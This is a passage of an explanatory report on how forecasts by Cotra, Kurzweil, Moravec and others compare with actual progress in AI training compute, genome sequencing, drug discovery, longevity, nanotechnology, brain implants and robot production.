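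### Cotra's change of question

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) that forecasters should estimate how much computing it takes to train a mind, rather than how much it takes to run one, as Moravec and Kurzweil had done. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

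Training a language model takes far more computation than running it. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and uses about two operations per parameter for each word fragment it writes. At ten fragments a second, that is 3.5 × 10^12 operations per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Training it took about 10^23 operations, which would take a machine of that speed roughly a thousand years. Moravec recognized this difference in 1998. He expected factories to train robots on computers a thousand times as powerful as those a robot could carry, then copy the results into every robot, but he did not account for this in his forecast date.

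Cotra did not know how much training transformative AI would need, so she used several biological reference points, or anchors:

- **A human lifetime.** A brain that does 10^15 operations per second for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, does 10^24 in total.
- **A brain-sized neural network.** Developers would train a network about as large as a brain with current methods. The total depends on whether the AI must learn from tasks that last seconds, weeks or years.
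- **The genome.** The network would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and developers would train it for much longer.
- **Evolution.** Developers would need to repeat all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and other animals, which comes to more than 10^40 operations.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution. She projected how much training developers could afford, based on company spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of training methods. The median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, relied mainly on her framework for the forecasts in his Cold Takes series *The Most Important Century*, which put transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

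Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares Cotra's forecast with what happened. She came close on company spending and the price of computing, and so largely foresaw the boom in data centres. Her largest error was in the efficiency of training methods, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled every year.

Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 program 44-fold, halving it about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not aim at it directly as they could at a simple image test. Later research found that methods improve faster on hard problems, where more easy gains are left. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

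Together, the inputs implied that effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more operations, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If transformative AI requires a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, about the gap assumed in Astral Codex Ten, it would arrive in about 22 years at the slower rate (2042) and about 12 at the faster one (2032). A fuller recalculation, using newer data in a later version of the model, gives 2030.

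Astral Codex Ten concludes that the anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days gives almost the same result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that estimating the computing needed for human-level AI is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle this yet, because the threshold is the one input that could not be checked against data from 2020 to 2025. The recalculated date of 2030 assumes the threshold is correct. Yudkowsky, who had always distrusted the anchors, expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation obsolete. That hasn't happened, but he was right that 2050 was too late.

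### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that computers would get much faster. But they argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how people think, and that this understanding does not double at regular intervals. They described a "complexity brake", in which the further scientists get into a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

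Kurzweil replied the same year in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* that software also improves exponentially. His example was a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so the algorithms doubled in speed about once a year, faster than the hardware did. But programmers already knew how to solve that problem, whereas Allen's complaint was about problems that nobody knew how to solve.

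Kurzweil's other reply, which he had already used in 2005, concerned the genome. He puts the design information for a human being at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, less than some commercial software, and most of that describes the brain. The finished brain holds far more information because the genome gives simple rules that cells apply billions of times with random variation, and because experience adds the rest. His example is the cerebellum, which has more than half of the brain's neurons but only a few types of cell in a repeating pattern. The argument shows that a compact design exists, but not that scientists can find it soon, because simple rules can be hard to work out from the finished brain.

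Allen and Greaves were right that understanding the human brain would take longer than Kurzweil expected. The detailed models he predicted of every human brain region are nowhere near completion. In 2024 neuroscientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and the human brain has several hundred thousand times as many. But Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that human-level abilities had to wait for such an understanding. Developers built systems that write, translate and program by training large neural networks on text, without a theory of how people do these things. Kurzweil was right in general terms when he wrote in 2005 that the task was to create a self-organising system that learns, not to write billions of rules by hand, although he expected the design to come from brain scans.

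### When brain-scale hardware arrived

In 2011, Japan's K computer became the first to reach Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second. He had expected supercomputers to reach that speed early in that decade.

Cheap hardware has been slower to match Kurzweil's forecast. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 for about $1,600, does about 3.3 × 10^14 of the low-precision operations that neural networks use every second, or roughly 2 × 10^14 per $1,000. That passes Moravec's threshold in the decade he named. In more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the card is about four times slower and falls just short of the threshold. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 operations per second around 2020, which is about 50 times the card's low-precision figure per $1,000 and even further above its 32-bit figure.

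No human-level machine appeared in 2011, so hardware as fast as a brain was not sufficient. AI systems also did not need such hardware to become cheap before they could improve. They improved most while developers were raising training compute four- to sixfold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3's 10^23 operations, the largest training runs would have passed Cotra's lifetime anchor of 10^24 by about 2022. The models of that year could not do everything a person can, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of the time. One likely reason is that people learn from much less data.

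Better algorithms contributed almost as much as extra computing to the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute. Computing grew 3.6-fold and algorithms improved 3.0-fold, which on a logarithmic scale is 54% and 46% of the growth. The two are not fully independent, because researchers need computing to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Around 2024 developers also began to let models compute for much longer before answering, and Astral Codex Ten notes that the length of the tasks they could complete then started to grow faster. The computing used to run a model, which Moravec and Kurzweil had tried to estimate, became important again.

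An error in the threshold also matters less when compute grows faster. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes in the biological estimates can move such forecasts by decades, while Astral Codex Ten found that they hardly moved the date. Both can be right, depending on the growth rate. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a threshold ten times higher delays the date by about a year. If spending stopped rising and methods stopped improving, growth would come only from the price-performance of AI chips, which improves about 30% a year, and the same tenfold error would delay the date by almost nine years.

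## Genetics and nanotechnology in the forecasts

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil describes three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). He expects machine intelligence to act in the physical world through these technologies. He treats all three as parts of one information revolution, so he expects medicine and manufacturing to improve about as fast as computing.

### Treating biology and matter as information

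Kurzweil's argument about biology starts from the fact that DNA is a digital code. Each rung of the molecule holds one of four letters, or two bits, and the whole human genome takes up about 800 million bytes. Ribosomes in cells make proteins by reading the letters in groups of three and linking amino acids in the order the groups specify. Kurzweil therefore sees disease and ageing as faults in a program, which people can correct once they can read, understand and rewrite the program.

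Kurzweil imagines a tabletop machine that builds physical goods molecule by molecule from a software description. The raw materials would cost pennies per pound, so nearly all the value of a computer or a coat would lie in its design file. He concludes that "all technologies will essentially become information technologies, including energy". The R stands for robotics, but he mainly uses it to mean AI that surpasses people, because he expects such AI to find its own ways of acting on the world.

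His dates depend on these technologies to different degrees:

| Date given in 2005 | Forecast event | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 2010s | Biotechnology reaches its peak | Genetics |
| About 2020 | $1,000 of hardware matches a brain | Computing |
| About 2025 | Machines build products molecule by molecule | Nanotechnology |
| About 2029 | Human-level AI | Computing, and brain scans from inside the blood vessels |
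| About 2030 | Nanorobots connect brains to computers | Nanotechnology |
| 2045 | Singularity | Computing for the date, nanotechnology for the merger |

Kurzweil's calculation of the 2045 date uses only the price of computing, the world's spending on it and the computing power of human brains. If nanotechnology failed, superintelligent machines could still arrive by then, but people would not merge with them, and the singularity would look more like the one Good and Vinge described. But the calculation also relies indirectly on nanotechnology, because Kurzweil expected molecular computers to keep price-performance growing after flat silicon chips reached their limits.

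Kurzweil expected molecular manufacturing a few years before human-level AI, though he thought either could speed up the other. A superhuman AI could solve the remaining design problems in nanotechnology, and nanotechnology could provide faster hardware and detailed brain scans. AI has since advanced far ahead of nanotechnology without using such scans.

### The price of reading a genome

The trend in genetics is better measured than the one in nanotechnology. Kurzweil's 2005 curve showed the price of sequencing, or reading, DNA halving every year and a half. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which reproduces the institute's figures, a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022. That is a 190,000-fold fall, or one halving every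 14 months. The price fell faster than Kurzweil's curve implied. His rate would have brought it down to about $6,800 over the same period, and a halving every two years, the pace of Moore's law, to about $74,000.

The fall was far from steady, however:

| Period | Cost of one genome | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2015 | $7 million to $1,250 | 8 months |
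| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,250 to about $525 | 5.3 years |

From January 2008, the cost figures reflect the centres' switch from Sanger sequencing, which handles DNA fragments more or less one at a time, to machines that read millions in parallel. More than two-thirds of the halvings in cost since 2001 came in the eight years around and after that switch. This pattern fits Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, but a forecaster who extended the recent trend forward from 2015 would have expected a genome to cost about a dollar by 2022.

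Progress may have picked up again. Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, claimed in 2024 that it could read a genome for as little as $200. This claim is hard to compare with NHGRI's cost figures, which include labour, administration and the machines themselves.

Kurzweil cited sequencing as a field that grew exponentially without anything like the chip industry's roadmap. That was a fair description of the 1990s, but from 2004 the US government paid researchers to reach a particular price through NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program*. A target therefore partly drove the later growth, as it does with Moore's law.

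NHGRI's figures also exclude most of the work done after the machine has read the DNA, including assembling the sequence, finding its variants and interpreting them. The curve therefore covers only the first of Kurzweil's three tasks, reading the genetic program, and nobody has a comparable curve for understanding it.

### From cheap sequencing to new drugs

Cheaper tools have not led straight to cures. New drugs became much more expensive to develop between 1950 and 2010, even as chemists and biologists gained computer-aided design, automated screening of thousands of compounds and, towards the end, cheap sequencing. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold over that period. Scannell and his co-authors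 had named the trend Eroom's law, Moore spelled backwards, in 2012. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* gives their rate as one halving every nine years.

Scannell puts much of the blame on earlier successes. When a drug's patent expires, other companies sell the same drug for about a tenth of the price. These generic drugs filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and fill over 90% today. A new drug for high blood pressure has to beat excellent pills that cost almost nothing, so companies move to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

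He also blames the laboratory models that companies use to decide which drugs to try in people. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks candidate drugs as tests in patients would. Suppose a company screens 1,000 candidates, 10 of which work, with a mouse test that passes nine of the 10 and 10% of the useless ones. The company then takes 108 candidates into human trials, and about 8% of them succeed. If robots let it screen 10,000 candidates for the same money, ten times as many good drugs and ten times as many bad ones pass the mouse test, so the success rate in people is still 8%. Because human trials are the expensive part, each successful drug costs nearly as much as before. A mouse test that passed only 1% of the useless candidates would raise the success rate to almost 50%.

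One of Kurzweil's own examples shows the harm a poor model can do. In 2005 he listed torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raises HDL or "good" cholesterol, among the exciting treatments for clogged arteries. Pfizer was spending a record billion dollars on testing it. The drug raised HDL by about 70%, but in December 2006 Pfizer stopped a trial of 15,000 people because 82 patients taking torcetrapib with a standard cholesterol drug had died, compared with 51 taking the standard drug alone. Researchers knew how to raise HDL but had misjudged what the higher level meant for patients.

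Kurzweil's picture of medicine as programming works much better where scientists know what a gene does. RNA interference, which silences a chosen gene by blocking its messages to the ribosome, was one of his leading examples in 2005, and the first drug based on it reached patients in 2018. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome. Testing and authorisation took another eleven months, which was still unusually fast. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used a gene-editing drug to treat a baby with a rare liver disorder. A team had designed the drug in six months for his particular mutation.

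These cases help explain the modest recovery since 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled from 20 to 30 a year, and Scannell credits genetic methods that match a disease mechanism to the patients who have it. Many of the new drugs are for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, so each one helps fewer people. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion and finds that the industry's problems continue despite recent stabilisation. Cheap sequencing has helped most with illnesses caused mainly by a single gene, but most people die of illnesses that involve many genes, age and habits.

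### Medicines that AI helped to design

Kurzweil looks to computer simulation to speed up drug research. In 2005 he expected that year's supercomputers to be able to work out how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein, which would let researchers design drugs quickly. The breakthrough came fifteen years later and by a different method, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes from a large collection of known ones. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that neural networks had begun to make major medical discoveries possible by simulating biology.

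Scannell expected AI to help with drug chemistry but to make only a modest difference to the industry in the near term. Chemistry had been getting easier for decades while drugs became more expensive, and the diseases that still need treatments have the least reliable training data. Early results mostly fit his view. Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group counted the molecules that AI had helped to discover and that had completed human trials by 2023. Between 80% and 90% passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that rate is typical. But only ten molecules had completed the second phase, so two or three more successes would have put the rate well above the usual one.

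The results from 2025 were stronger. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was small and short, but it tested a target chosen by AI, and Scannell regards choosing a good target as the hard step. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. Its target was already known, and chemists found the molecule with the help of physics simulations and machine learning. But Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug developers, dropped its most advanced drug in May 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

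AI can already shorten the search for a molecule, and rentosertib suggests that it can sometimes find the right target. To reverse Eroom's law, AI would have to find the right targets regularly for common diseases and raise the success rate in patients. There are too few drugs so far to tell whether it will.

### From new drugs to longer lives

In 2005 Kurzweil described three "bridges" to a much longer life: current medical knowledge, then biotechnology, then nanotechnology. He expected biotechnology to provide the means to stop, and in many cases reverse, each disease and ageing process between 2015 and 2025. In 2024 he predicted that in the early 2030s medical progress would give people back a year of life for every year they age, which advocates call longevity escape velocity.

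His main source on the biology was Aubrey de Grey, then at Cambridge University, who compares the body to a house that lasts as long as someone keeps repairing it. De Grey listed seven kinds of damage that build up with age, such as mutations, lost cells and waste products inside cells, and proposed a repair for each. He expected laboratories to rejuvenate old mice convincingly within ten years and human treatments to follow five to ten years later. The ten years have passed without that result in mice. In 2025 researchers in Germany reported that two existing cancer drugs, given together, lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%, but they started the treatment in early adulthood, so the drugs slowed ageing and did not reverse it.

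Life expectancy has not accelerated either. In the United States it rose from about 77.5 years in 2005 to 79.0 in 2024, after a sharp fall during the pandemic. That is a gain of about one month a year, compared with the twelve required for escape velocity. Worldwide it rose by about five years over the same period, largely because fewer children died and more people with HIV received treatment. Neither trend is exponential. The highest national life expectancy in the world rose along a nearly straight line from 1840 to 2000, by about 2.5 years a decade, even though medicine changed greatly in that time.

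Kurzweil quotes the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas, who estimated that preventing 50% of medically preventable conditions would raise life expectancy above 150 years, preventing 90% above 500, and preventing 99% above 1,000. Such gains are harder to achieve than they look, because an adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age. Halving the risk at every age therefore gives a person the risk of someone eight years younger, and adds about eight years of life. A tenfold cut equals 3.3 halvings and adds about 27 years, and a hundredfold cut equals 6.6 and adds about 53. From a starting life expectancy of 79, that gives about 87, 106 and 132 years. To reach Freitas's figures, medicine would have to stop the risk from doubling with age, which curing separate diseases doesn't do.

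Kurzweil could fairly reply that this is why de Grey aims at the underlying damage. That would be the right target, and experiments on simple animals show that the rate of ageing can change. Kurzweil cites a worm that lived six times its normal span after researchers altered its genes. But nobody has measured a trend in the repair of human ageing that could supply a date, and there is no agreed unit for measuring one. In 2005 Kurzweil, aged 56 and taking 250 supplements a day, reported that a clinic had measured his biological age as 40, but he admitted that experts did not agree on how to measure it. The early 2030s date is therefore a guess about how much AI will speed up biology.

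### From smaller chips to molecular machines

Kurzweil does have a trend curve for nanotechnology. In 2005 the smallest features on chips were shrinking by half every 5.4 years in each dimension, which doubled the number that fit on a square millimetre every 2.7 years. Mechanical devices were shrinking too. He concluded that most electronic and many mechanical technologies would have features below 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) by the 2020s, and he expected full molecular manufacturing in about 2025.

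The second date does not follow from the first. Chip features measured about 90 nanometres in 2004. At Kurzweil's rate they would have shrunk to 6 nanometres, or about 25 silicon atoms, by 2025, and would not reach the width of one atom until about 2050. The actual pace was a little slower. The finest wires in leading chips are now about 11 nanometres wide, which implies a halving every seven years, although manufacturers use smaller numbers in the chips' names.

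Chip feature size also doesn't measure progress toward the molecular manufacturing that Kurzweil's forecast needs. Chipmakers use light and chemicals to print flat patterns, acting on enormous numbers of atoms at once and accepting small variations among them. A machine that can build any object has to put each molecule in a chosen place in three dimensions. Printing smaller patterns doesn't show how to do that, so forecasters cannot use the trend in chip feature size to predict when molecular manufacturing will become possible.

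### Drexler's assembler and Smalley's objection

Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularised molecular manufacturing, combined two older ideas. The physicist Richard Feynman had argued in a 1959 lecture that no law of physics prevents arranging matter atom by atom. Von Neumann had described a robot that builds a copy of itself from a sea of spare parts. Drexler's molecular assembler is such a robot, with atoms and fragments of molecules as the parts. A central computer broadcasts instructions to huge numbers of tiny robot arms, and the tip of each arm carries a reactive fragment to an exact spot, where it forms a chemical bond. Drexler would keep the inside of the machine close to a vacuum to exclude stray molecules, and would build in a diamond-like form of carbon because heat disturbs the positions of atoms less in a stiff material.

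Such a machine would be useful only if it could work fast enough. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so one arm that placed a billion atoms a second would need more than a million years to make it. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, raised this objection in 2001. Kurzweil accepts the arithmetic and answers that an assembler would use up to 10^18 arms. At a million atoms a second each, they could build a kilogram in under a minute. Nobody could make so many arms one by one, so the first would have to copy itself, and its copies would have to do the same. Sixty doublings would turn one arm into about 10^18, which would take two months if each arm took a day to copy itself. Self-copying is therefore essential to the economics of the idea, but it also raises the fear that such machines could multiply out of control.

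Smalley objected that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, that so many fingers would not fit, and that atoms would stick to them and could not be released. Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that his design had no fingers and would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells. Smalley then accepted that enzymes build precisely, but argued that they need water, and that chemistry in water can make little beyond wood, flesh and bone. Drexler answered that, by his calculations, mechanical arms could control suitable reactions about a million times a second. Smalley wrote back that pushing two molecules together no more produces a chosen reaction than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. Kurzweil, who sides with Drexler, adds that the chemist Alexander Klibanov showed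 in 1984 that enzymes can work without water.

Drexler had the stronger argument about what is possible in principle. Ribosomes prove that a molecular machine can follow instructions and assemble a precise product, and Smalley gave up his claim that this was impossible. But a ribosome joins only amino acids, in a chemical environment refined by billions of years of evolution. Its existence does not prove that anyone can build a diamond machine that makes computers, still less that anyone could do it by 2025. Smalley's remaining objection, that chemists had no demonstrated way to build general objects like this, could be answered only by laboratory work.

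The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, considered the question in a 2006 review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee found that theorists could calculate what such manufacturing systems might do, but nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency they would achieve, or say which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The review left Drexler's idea open as a research goal but did not support any date for achieving it.

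### What exists in 2026

Kurzweil's date for molecular manufacturing has passed, and no laboratory has built an assembler, though chemists have built parts of one. Ben Feringa, whose 58-atom light-driven motor Kurzweil described in 2005, shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines. In 2013 a team at the University of Manchester made a molecule that travels along a thread, picks up amino acids and joins them in order, as a ribosome does. The team ran about 10^18 copies in parallel, the number in Kurzweil's assembler, and obtained a few milligrams of product. Each machine took about twelve hours to add one amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds more than ten a second. Researchers can also fold DNA into boxes, hinges and arms, and push single atoms around a surface with a microscope tip, but none of these methods can yet make everyday objects.

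Billions of people have received a simpler form of nanomedicine in the COVID-19 vaccines of Moderna and Pfizer, which carry genetic instructions in droplets of fat about 100 nanometres wide. The droplets protect the instructions and help them into cells, but have no motor, sensor or computer. Kurzweil had described particles of this kind as an early stage, before the nanorobots designed by Freitas. Those nanorobots, which include artificial red blood cells that would let a runner sprint for fifteen minutes without breathing, exist only as designs.

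Actual robots are much larger than the nanorobots Kurzweil forecasts. In late 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented a swimming robot with its own sensors and a tiny computer. It is about 300 micrometres long, the size of a grain of salt, while a capillary is 5 to 10 micrometres wide. To fit, the robot would have to shrink roughly fortyfold, or a little over five halvings. At Kurzweil's rate of one halving every 5.4 years, that would happen in the 2050s. In 2024 he still expected nanorobots to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to the cloud during the 2030s.

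Brain implants have made progress without nanorobots. In January 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 people in its trials, most of them paralysed and able to control a computer by thought. Its device records through 1,024 electrodes on threads that a surgical robot inserts into the brain. Researchers in California restored speech to a man with the nerve disease ALS, using 256 electrodes and software that turned his attempts to speak into words with 97% accuracy. Synchron, a competitor, delivers its implant through a vein, which avoids opening the skull. This is the closest anyone has come to Kurzweil's route, but the implant has only 16 electrodes.

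These devices help people send out what they already intend to say or do. Kurzweil's merger also requires machines to add to people's thinking, from billions of points throughout the brain. Going from about a thousand electrodes to a billion takes 20 doublings. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s, and at that pace 20 doublings would take 140 years. Reaching a billion electrodes by 2045 would require a doubling every year, and reaching it by the mid-2030s would require one about every six months. Kurzweil's date is reachable only if implants start to improve as fast as computers, and so far they have improved at the pace of surgery and materials.

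### When a cheaper input predicts the outcome

Forecasters can use the falling cost of an input to predict the price of a product if the input makes up most of the product's cost and people already know how to make the product from it. Both conditions hold for many uses of computing and some uses of DNA sequencing, such as testing a child for known genetic disorders, where reading the DNA used to be the obstacle and doctors know what to look for.

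When an input is a small part of the total cost, further falls in its price soon make little difference. If an input accounts for a share s of the total, making it free reduces the total to 1 − s of what it was. If laboratory work made up a third of a drug's budget, free laboratory work would cut the drug's cost by a third, which is less than a single halving, however many times the price of laboratory tools had halved. Where progress is held up by a lack of knowledge, as with common diseases, ageing and molecular assembly, there may be no price trend to extrapolate.

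A cheap input can still get around this limit if it replaces the scarce one. Kurzweil's best remaining argument is that AI may do this by predicting which drugs will work in patients and by finding the chemistry that Drexler's machines need. If AI does so for drugs, Scannell's framework suggests that the share of new drugs that succeed in phase II trials should rise well above its usual level. For molecular manufacturing, the sign would be an artificial machine that builds something other than a short chain of amino acids, at a speed closer to a ribosome's.

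## Robotics and automated production

Kurzweil uses "robotics" mainly to mean AI that surpasses people, while other forecasters use it to mean machines that can dig, weld, carry and repair. These forecasters want to know how soon AI could build power stations, factories and chip plants without waiting for human workers. Progress towards one goal may not bring the other much closer. For example, an AI that proves a famous theorem is a step towards Kurzweil's robotics, but it may still be unable to clear a jammed conveyor belt.

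### How robots could double their own number

A company that doubles its machines today also needs more people to run them, and it can't produce workers the way it produces machines. Robots that mined ore, made parts and assembled other robots would remove that limit, because doubling the number of robots could double the rate at which new ones are built. In Forethought's chip production loop, which is based on this idea, robots build and run chip plants, the chips train better AI, and the AI designs better robots. Forethought expects this loop to start last, since robotics has advanced slowly, but gives it about an 80% chance of accelerating once it runs, compared with about 50% for the software loop. It describes these estimates as very rough, and they exclude the effects of regulation and conflict.

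*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 companion paper, applies the argument to the whole economy. It estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology, and that robots would improve as their numbers grew. Based on how fast past industries improved, from farming to computer chips, it projects that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

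Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, derives a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He starts from input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The US tables for 2017 show what each of 402 industries bought from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining used to make a tonne of aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. Von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries in such a table can grow together if they reinvest all their output. Binder replaced human labour in the model with robots and chips, kept the production methods of 2017, and found that output could double about once a year. When he included construction time, the doubling time was still well under two years.

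US output currently takes decades to double, mainly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Extra factories would stand idle without staff, but robots could staff them, making it profitable to reinvest far more. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth, because they would make up a small share of total output.

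He also argues that companies would want the robots. If a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. This calculation leaves out electricity and repairs and assumes the robot works as fast as the person.

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right machines. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. His calculation also assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and it does not estimate when this growth would begin.

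### From five million robots to 3.5 billion

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed just over 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. If factories continue to retire old robots at about the present rate, the number in use will keep growing by about 9% a year.

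The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. One robot for each would take 700 times as many robots as factories have now, or about 9.5 doublings:

| Growth of the robot stock | Doubling time | Years to reach 3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Present rate, 9% a year | 8 years | 76 |
| Self-copying, with slow construction | 2 years | 19 |
| Self-copying once a year | 1 year | 9.5 |
| Once a year at first, with the rate doubling after every three doublings | 1 year, then falling | 5 |

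At the present rate the robots would arrive around 2101. The other rows start from the day when robots can do all the work of copying themselves, and they leave out the slow first years that Binder describes. A robot that worked all 168 hours of the week could do the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks, so two fewer doublings would be needed. That would save almost 17 years at the present rate and two years at yearly doubling.

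The starting figure is generous, however, because most of the 5 million are arms that stand in one place and repeat programmed movements. Binder argues that the arms are good enough. They have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have done skilled work through remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s. Companies have lacked a cheap way to control the machines without a person operating them or programming every movement.

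### Sales and prices of humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt to build a machine that can take over a person's job without changes to the workplace. The federation counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, excluding consumer robots, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 (cited in Fortune, 2026).

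Sales have since grown quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments in the first half of 2026 at over 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reported that Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

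Few of these robots do factory work. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. The last two shares amount to about 4,000 humanoids, compared with an average of about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots per half-year in 2025. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, which fits Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes work such as greeting visitors and performing in shows. ITHome describes the factory and warehouse projects as still at the proof-of-concept stage. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with at most a few dozen humanoids per plant. Humanoids often still need a person to steer them remotely, according to a federation release reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global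 Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

Humanoid robot prices are already close to the level the argument requires. According to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell the full-sized Optimus for $20,000.

Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. If shipments kept tripling, they would reach 3.5 billion a year in about ten years. Other forecasters expect much slower growth, with Bank of America forecasting 1.2 million shipments in 2030 and Smart Analytics Global half a million. The present growth depends on human workers and investors, so it is not evidence that robots can build robots.

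### How often robots succeed

Robots do best on tasks they have trained for. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI model trained on 22.9 hours of recordings of people controlling a two-armed robot. The model completed 88.6% of its attempts, compared with 42.9% for π0.5, an earlier leading model, but each task had only five attempts. It did about as well under unfamiliar conditions, including under a disco light. *RxBrain* (2026) gives firmer results because it reports 100 attempts per task on real robots. Its model succeeded 97% of the time at setting a table, 95% at folding and storing glasses, and 68% at picking up rubbish.

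Robots succeed less often at longer or more varied tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives success rates of 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, and 12% on household tasks. The 12% comes from the BEHAVIOR-1K test, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* describes a related competition with 50 tasks, such as making toast or tidying a room, that require a robot to move around the house. The AI Index calls these real household tasks, but BEHAVIOR runs in simulated homes, so the gap reflects the length and complexity of the tasks rather than the difference between software and the physical world.

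*RobotWorld* (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models can control many kinds of robot. OpenAI's Astra completed 16 of 84 tasks and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 13. The five models tested solved 21 different tasks between them. Each model had one attempt per task, so a gap of three tasks means little. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because such jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. The low totals matter for this argument because today's models can do a great deal of remote work and still fail at most of these tasks. However, they cannot yet do every remote job, so his claim remains untested.

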